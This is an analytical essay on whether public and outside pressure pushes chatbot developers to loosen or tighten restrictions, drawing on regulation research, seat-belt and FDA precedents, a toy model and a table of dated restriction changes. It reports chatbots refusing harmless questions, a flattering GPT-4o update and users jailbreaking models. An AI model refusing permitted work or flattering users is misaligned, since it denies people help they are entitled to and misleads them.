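False negatives are much harder to measure in ordinary use than false positives. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous and a filter catches 95% of those. The filter would miss a dangerous request about once in every 200,000 requests, and a reviewer who read 100,000 requests at random would probably find none of the misses. Developers therefore need a fixed set of dangerous prompts, but publishing it would help attackers and let the prompts leak into training data. An outside body could hold the set,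 run it after every entry in the developer's log, and publish only the counts.

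## Whether the pressure runs mainly toward permissiveness

Researchers with a full log of a developer's changes could count how often it had loosened its chatbot's restrictions, but they couldn't tell from the log whether the pressure on it ran mainly in that direction. People who think it does argue that users notice a restriction at once while nobody sees the harm it prevents, that a restriction burdens a few customers heavily and benefits everyone else only slightly, and that unhappy users can switch to a rival. Each claim is true of only some restrictions.

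### What people can see

When a chatbot refuses a harmless question, the user knows immediately and can post a screenshot. If a refusal stops someone from learning how to make a poison, the intended victim never finds out. Developers therefore hear from users who were wrongly refused, but not from the people their restrictions protected.

However, a harm that a restriction failed to prevent can attract far more attention than a refusal. Soroka and McAdams (2015), in *News, Politics, and Negativity*, measured viewers' physiological responses to real news stories and found that negative stories produced stronger and longer-lasting reactions. A teenager's death after months of conversation with ChatGPT is a negative story in this sense, whereas people would mostly find a blocked question about caterpillars funny.

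Being able to see what a chatbot did therefore helps anyone who can show a loss, whether or not they use it. The Raine family could quote their son's conversations in court, but people who didn't know about Fable 5's hidden limits couldn't complain about them.

### Who pays and who benefits

The economist Mancur Olson used the term "latent group" for people who share an interest but are too scattered to organise. *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Coffee, 2012) applies the idea to investors. In ordinary times, smaller and better-funded industry groups dominate financial rulemaking. A crisis then encourages politicians and campaigners to organise investors, and strict laws follow. Once the crisis fades, the industry regains its influence, enforcement weakens and legislators start to cut the law back. Coffee calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve". Less than two years after the US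 passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its rules on executive pay had already become much looser.

Coffee adds that no group naturally presses for protection against a general financial collapse. Even investors' representatives may side with the banks, because safer banks may lend less and so reduce employment. Filters against catastrophic misuse have a similar problem. Everyone is slightly safer if a chatbot won't help design a virus, but patients who want new treatments may side with the scientists whose questions the filters block.

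The political scientist James Q. Wilson distinguished how a policy's costs are distributed from how its benefits are distributed. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, he developed the theory most fully in his 1980 book of the same name, after sending students into government agencies to test the claim that industries capture their regulators. His typology has four categories, which The Regulatory Review's *Jim Wilson* (2012) calls majoritarian, entrepreneurial, clientelist and interest-group. These categories might apply to chatbots as follows.

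| | Cost spread over many people | Cost falls on a few |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefit spread over many people** | Majoritarian: less flattery for everyone | Entrepreneurial: a filter on virology |
| **Benefit goes to a few** | Clientelist: a ban on undressing people in photographs | Interest-group: limits on erotic role-play, with companion users against worried parents |

Some restrictions protect people who have strong reasons to demand them. The people in Grok's pictures had a great deal to gain from a limit, and most other users had little to lose. Bereaved parents likewise have a much stronger reason to sue OpenAI than any single subscriber has to defend the way ChatGPT talks to teenagers. These cases don't fit the argument that pressure runs mainly toward permissiveness, which depends on every restriction being like the virology filter, where the public isn't paying attention and needs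 someone to take up its cause.

Scattered people can also stay organised after a crisis. Ziegler and Woolley (2015), in *After Dodd-Frank*, found that small reform groups kept financial regulation in the public eye and supplied expertise while officials wrote the detailed rules. Industry dominated the outcome less than it had after earlier reforms. Wilson's categories help identify who is likely to apply pressure, but *A Framework for Considering Where and How Policy Is Determined* warns that they do not reliably predict who will win.

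### Where unhappy users can go

A user who dislikes a refusal can quickly try another chatbot, but a stranger whom the refusal protects can't put pressure on the company by leaving.

A regulator could remove this advantage by imposing the same rule on every developer, so that none would lose customers by obeying it. Governments have mostly not done this in the cases described here. Indonesia and Malaysia banned Grok, the US placed export controls on two Anthropic models, and the state attorneys general sued OpenAI. Each action applied to one company, and users could still go to its rivals. A common rule also would not stop users from complaining to the people who made it, as American drivers did in the 1970s.

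### Blame and alarm

Other research gives reasons to expect too much caution. Weaver (1986) argues in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. Chatbot company executives answer to customers and investors instead of voters, but their incentives are similar. Thousands of useful answers about medicines earn them little credit, while one answer that contributes to a death can bring a lawsuit. If they worry most about such cases, they will probably be quick to add restrictions and slow to loosen them.

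The same sensitivity to losses can also work in users' favour. A restriction added after launch takes away something people already had, so they should resist it more than one that was there from the start. The grief over Replika's companions fits this pattern. Fable 5 fits it less well, because users objected to a biology filter that had been there since launch, although some of them may have been comparing the model with Anthropic's earlier, less restricted ones.

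*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) explains how public alarm can grow out of proportion to a danger. People tend to judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall an example. When a claim about a risk spreads, some people repeat it because they assume others know more than they do, and some to avoid disapproval. Each repetition makes the claim easier to recall and therefore more believable. Kuran and Sunstein call this an availability cascade and note that activists can start one deliberately, sometimes to good effect.

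One of their examples is Love Canal, a waste site near Niagara Falls. They write that people still feared it two decades after scientists had found the alleged health hazards essentially unfounded. A policy can outlast its evidence because anyone who questions it becomes unpopular and has little chance of changing anything alone. For chatbots, this predicts that restrictions will tighten suddenly after a shocking case and then stay whether or not they work. Coffee's cycle predicts the same tightening, but then a slow erosion.

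Kuran and Sunstein also point out that a cascade can make a real danger look small. The jokes about Fable 5 and caterpillars may have done this by spreading the impression that the filter stopped only silly questions. Anthropic could have corrected that impression by describing dangerous requests the filter had caught, but a company has good reasons not to publicise those.

Public complaints can also misrepresent what most people privately think, so Kuran and Sunstein recommend anonymous surveys. A developer that wants to know whether users object to a restriction would learn more by surveying a random sample than by counting posts. The #keep4o posts, for example, came largely from committed campaigners.

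### The seat-belt interlock

Customers may object to a safety rule even when it binds a whole industry, as they did with the US seat-belt interlock. From 15 August 1973, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) required an interlock in every new passenger car that lacked automatic protection such as air bags. The engine would not start until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. The agency intended the interlock as a stopgap until automatic systems were ready.

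Seat belt interlocks increased belt use at first. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) describes a study in which observers in and around six cities found that 59% of drivers in 1974 cars with interlocks wore belts, compared with 28% in 1973 cars that had only a buzzer and a light. A second study, in 19 cities, found 67% and 28%. But many drivers disconnected or bypassed the interlock, and belt use in these cars declined.

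Others complained to their representatives. About a year after the requirement took effect, Congress prohibited NHTSA from requiring interlocks or any continuous buzzer lasting more than eight seconds. The brief warning that replaced the interlock had almost no effect on belt use. In a test with rental cars at Phoenix airport, 13.1% of drivers wore belts with the warning and 12.8% without any reminder. A few years later, Automotive Fleet reported a survey that put overall belt use at about 20%, down from 25% three years earlier.

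The National Academies committee that reviewed the episode noted that drivers can defeat a safety device they find too intrusive by disabling it, buying a different car or taking political action. Chatbot users can likewise jailbreak the model, switch to a rival product or lobby. The committee also observed that most people who habitually wear a seat belt would rarely notice even a very intrusive device. Similarly, someone who uses a chatbot to plan holidays never encounters a filter on pathogens.

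The interlock also had faults that a better rule could have avoided. Many drivers found the belts uncomfortable, the sensors were unreliable, and NHTSA had done little testing beforehand. In the one earlier study it had funded, a third of drivers of rental cars with reminders or interlocks said they would disconnect the system in their own car. Drivers may have objected as much to a bad device as to the idea that they should wear a belt.

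After Congress's decision, the public came to accept compulsion in another form. State laws that penalised drivers for not wearing a belt, together with well-publicised enforcement, largely account for a rise in use from about 14% in 1984 to about 75% in the early 2000s. Stronger reminders took much longer, so complaints that had succeeded within about a year were still affecting car safety half a century later. Congress eased its restriction on reminders in 2012, and a rule that NHTSA completed in January 2025 required better front-seat warnings from September 2026. NHTSA estimates that the rule will save about 50 lives a year. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2026) postponed the deadlines after the agency received petitions against parts of the rule.

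A seat belt mainly protects the person who wears it, so the drivers who complained were the people NHTSA was trying to protect. The interlock is therefore more like restrictions on emotional conversation than filters on biology, which mostly protect people other than the user.

### Drug approval

Critics of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) say that public pressure makes the agency too cautious. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, an essay on a website that campaigns for FDA reform, points out that the victims of a harmful drug are easy to identify. Reporters can interview their parents, and Congress can summon the officials who approved the drug. A patient who dies for lack of a drug still awaiting approval may never have heard of that drug.

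The essay quotes Henry Miller, who led the FDA team that reviewed genetically engineered human insulin in the early 1980s. His team was ready to recommend approval after four months, at a time when the average review took more than two and a half years. Miller says his supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. *Drug Evaluations* makes the same criticism in statistical terms, arguing that the system focuses on not approving bad drugs and largely ignores the good drugs it rejects.

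The case that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is too cautious is one-sided, and others criticise it for being too lax. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) describes how recalls of drugs such as the painkiller Vioxx led some people to accuse the FDA of yielding to the industry, while patient groups and investors still blamed it for slowing innovation.

In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) used data on the burden of disease to estimate the harm done by approving drugs that don't work and by rejecting drugs that do. They then calculated which standard of proof would do the least harm overall. The conventional standard accepts a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. According to another version of the study, the best figure for pancreatic cancer would be 27.9%, so the conventional standard is far too strict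 for that disease, which is usually fatal and which the study assumes has no existing treatment. The conventional standard is too lenient for prostate cancer, which is less deadly. Whether the FDA is too strict or too lenient therefore depends on the disease, and a chatbot's filters could likewise be too strict on schoolbook biology and too loose on another topic.

The FDA can face the same kind of pressure as chatbot companies when patients know what they are missing. As recently as the 1970s, patients had almost no part in its decisions. *Unhealthy Pharmaceutical Regulation* discusses several scholars' claim that AIDS campaigners' demands for quicker access drove changes to drug regulation in the 1980s and 1990s. One person it quotes said that officials "didn't realize they were protecting people to death".

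In a more recent case, the FDA asked Sarepta in July 2025 to stop all shipments of Elevidys, a gene therapy for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Three patients who had received one of Sarepta's gene therapies had died, two of them after taking Elevidys. Ten days later, the FDA recommended that shipments resume for patients who could walk, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA takes U-turn on Sarepta's Elevidys*. An analyst quoted by BioPharma Dive attributed the reversal to pressure from patients and a rebuke from senior government figures.

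The agency also had medical reasons for lifting the halt for patients who could walk. The treatment-related deaths had occurred among patients who could not, and for them the halt remained. AABB's *Sarepta Resumes Select Gene Therapy Shipments Following FDA Recommendation* (2025) reports that investigators had found the death of an 8-year-old boy in Brazil to be unrelated to the drug. Evidence and pressure are hard to separate even at an agency that researchers have studied for decades. RAPS (2026), a society for regulatory professionals, reported on a review that found outside influence on the FDA's decisions difficult to measure.

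The two precedents point in opposite directions because different people could see what they had lost. Drivers knew what had stopped their cars from starting, but most patients can't miss a drug they have never heard of. Like the drivers, chatbot users know when they have been refused. Whether anyone pushes for tighter restrictions depends on whether the harm from a chatbot's answers is as easy to trace as a death from an approved drug.

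### A simple model of strictness

A small model with invented numbers illustrates how much depends on the frequency of visible harm. Let *s* be a chatbot's strictness, from 0 for no restrictions to 1 for the strictest possible. Each week, complaints lower *s* by 0.05*s*, so a stricter chatbot loosens faster. An incident also occurs each week with probability 0.1(1 − *s*), and the developer responds by raising *s* by 0.2.

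The average weekly change in *s* is −0.05*s* + 0.2 × 0.1(1 − *s*), which simplifies to 0.02 − 0.07*s*. This is zero when *s* = 0.02/0.07, or about 0.29. At that level, complaints lower *s* by about 0.014 a week, and an incident raises it by 0.2 roughly once every 14 weeks.

Counting changes can give the wrong answer when loosening comes in small steps and tightening in large ones. In such a case, a chatbot could loosen in about 13 weeks out of 14 even though the pressures to loosen and to tighten balance exactly. Microsoft followed this pattern with Bing Chat, which it capped once before raising the limits seven times.

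If incidents are 100 times rarer, as they might be for catastrophic misuse, the balance falls to 0.0002/0.0502, or about 0.004. An incident then occurs about once every 19 years, and complaints undo half of the developer's response within 14 weeks and 93% within a year. In the model, every incident raises strictness by 0.2, whether it is an embarrassing conversation or a disaster that kills thousands.

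That is unrealistic, but a stronger response changes less than one might expect. Other assumptions matter more.

| Assumptions | Strictness at balance |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.29 |
| Incidents 100 times rarer | 0.004 |
| Incidents 100 times rarer, and each one makes the chatbot fully strict | 0.02 |
| Incidents 100 times rarer, and complaints 100 times weaker | 0.29 |
| Incidents 100 times rarer, but safety tests prompt tightening as often as incidents used to | 0.29 |
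| Incidents 100 times rarer, and a court order forbids anything below 0.5 | About 0.5 |

The near-zero result assumes that a developer tightens safeguards only after harm has occurred. But Anthropic blocked nearly all biology questions on Fable 5 without waiting for an incident, so developers can also act on tests and forecasts. The result also assumes that complaints lead developers to loosen every safeguard at the same rate. A filter that covers only biological weapons annoys few people and could stay in place for years even without an incident, while one that also blocks school biology draws constant complaints.

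In the model, every complaint also counts as a demand for less protection. If a developer responds to complaints with a better classifier, protection doesn't have to fall. Finally, a strictness of 0.29 isn't necessarily too low, since the model doesn't include a standard for how strict a chatbot ought to be.

### The cases by direction

The table classifies 21 changes to deployed chatbots or to plans for them. Delays are measured from the complaint or demand unless otherwise noted.

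| Change | Direction | Main source of pressure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat capped at 5 turns, February 2023 | Tighter | Both: journalists and users | 10 days after launch |
| Bing Chat's cap raised, February to June 2023 | Looser | Users | 4 days for the first rise |
| Replika ends erotic role-play, February 2023 | Tighter | Outside: Italian regulator | Days |
| Replika's old version returns for existing users, March 2023 | Looser | Users | About 7 weeks |
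| Llama 2 loses its recommended system prompt, 2023 | Looser | Outside: researchers | Unknown |
| GPT-4o's flattering update withdrawn, April 2025 | Tighter, in what it endorsed | Users | Days |
| GPT-4o returns for subscribers, August 2025 | Looser | Users | Days |
| ChatGPT reroutes sensitive messages, September 2025 | Tighter | Outside: Raine lawsuit | About a month |
| ChatGPT's parental controls, September 2025 | Tighter | Outside: parents, campaigners, Senate | About 5 weeks |
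| Grok-4-fast answers more political requests | Looser | Outside: SpeechMap | Unknown |
| ChatGPT becomes warmer, November 2025 | Looser, in tone | Users | About 4 weeks after Altman's promise |
| ChatGPT's router removed from cheaper plans, December 2025 | Looser | Users | About 11 weeks after rerouting began |
| Grok's image limits, January 2026 | Tighter | Outside: governments | About a week after a weaker limit |
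| ChatGPT's adult mode shelved, March 2026 | Planned loosening cancelled | Outside: advisers, investors | About 2 months after advisers objected |
| Fable 5's hidden limits disclosed, June 2026 | Restriction kept | Users | 1 day |
| Fable 5's cybersecurity filter, July 2026 | Tighter | Outside: US government | 19 days |
| Fable 5's biology filter, August 2026 | Looser | Users | About 8 weeks |
| ChatGPT for Teens, August 2026 | Tighter | Outside: families, campaigners, Florida | About a year |
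| Gemini's filters, August 2026 | Tighter | Unknown | Unknown |
| Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter, September 2026 | Looser | Users | 2 months after the July tightening |
| ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past attacks, October 2026 | Tighter | Outside: states, campaigners | 16 days after eight states sued |

Users mostly pushed for looser restrictions. They were the main source of pressure in nine of these cases, and seven of those ended in a loosening. The other two ended in the withdrawal of GPT-4o's flattering update and the disclosure of Fable 5's hidden limits. In at least two of the seven, Bing Chat's cap and Fable 5's biology filter, the developer had already planned to loosen the restriction, so users may have affected only the timing.

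Outside pressure mostly ran toward restriction. Of the ten cases, seven were tightenings and one was a cancelled loosening. The other two were loosenings, and the pressure for them came from people who test chatbots: SpeechMap and the researchers who criticised Llama 2. So people who aren't ordinary customers can press for a looser chatbot, especially if they measure its refusals.

The table shows no clear direction for all the pressure combined, with nine loosenings and ten tightenings. This near-tie depends on which changes are counted and how. Counting each of Bing Chat's seven increases separately would give 15 loosenings. Excluding the three changes that mainly affected ChatGPT's character would leave seven loosenings and nine tightenings.

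The table also omits differences between model generations, because it is rarely clear who pressed for them. Successive versions of Claude, Llama and GPT-3.5 mostly refused less, while Gemini 1.5 Pro refused far more than its predecessor. Including these changes would tip the count toward loosening.

The delays do not show that users get faster results than anyone else, since both groups sometimes succeeded within days and sometimes waited weeks or months. But outside pressure usually starts late, because somebody has to connect the harm with the chatbot first. Adam Raine's parents, for example, sued about four months after he died.

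The direction of the pressure also depends on the subject. Outside pressure produced tighter limits on what chatbots tell teenagers, on images of real people and on violence, all areas with identifiable victims. On biology and cybersecurity, the only tightening followed a government order, and Anthropic partly reversed that tightening two months later. No publicly identified victim of a biological attack has sued a chatbot company, so people blocked by the biology filter faced little organised opposition from outside.

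### The restrictions nobody hears about

A list of this kind overrepresents reversals, because journalists write about a restriction when users revolt or a company backs down, and rarely when it stays in place. Suppose developers introduce 100 restrictions and later reverse ten. If the press covers all ten reversals and only five of the 90 restrictions that remain, a reader will find 15 cases and conclude that developers reverse two-thirds of their restrictions, when the true share is a tenth.

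Some complaints are known to have failed. OpenAI retired GPT-4o despite the protests, and a Microsoft executive defended Bing Chat's limit of 30 turns. Many restrictions never become controversial. For example, nobody seems to have campaigned for Claude Opus to answer the clearly harmful prompts it refused in RefusalBench.

Outside pressure also has failures that go unreported. A parent who writes to a company and gets no reply seldom becomes a news story, and neither does a campaigner's report that changes nothing. Negative news holds people's attention for longer, so the cases that become known are probably the most shocking ones, which are also the most likely to produce a response. The table may therefore exaggerate how often each side gets what it wants.

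Other changes go unreported because nobody notices them, as could easily have happened with ChatGPT's missing hotline numbers. Nobody knows whether most unannounced changes loosen or tighten a chatbot's restrictions.

A fairer test would start with the restrictions instead of the complaints. Anthropic publishes dated system prompts, for example, so a researcher could list every restriction in one month's prompts, without knowing which had caused trouble, and check how many remained a year later. The researcher could then search for complaints about each restriction and compare how long the unpopular ones lasted with how long the others did. This test would cover only written instructions, since developers do not publish similar records for their training or classifiers.
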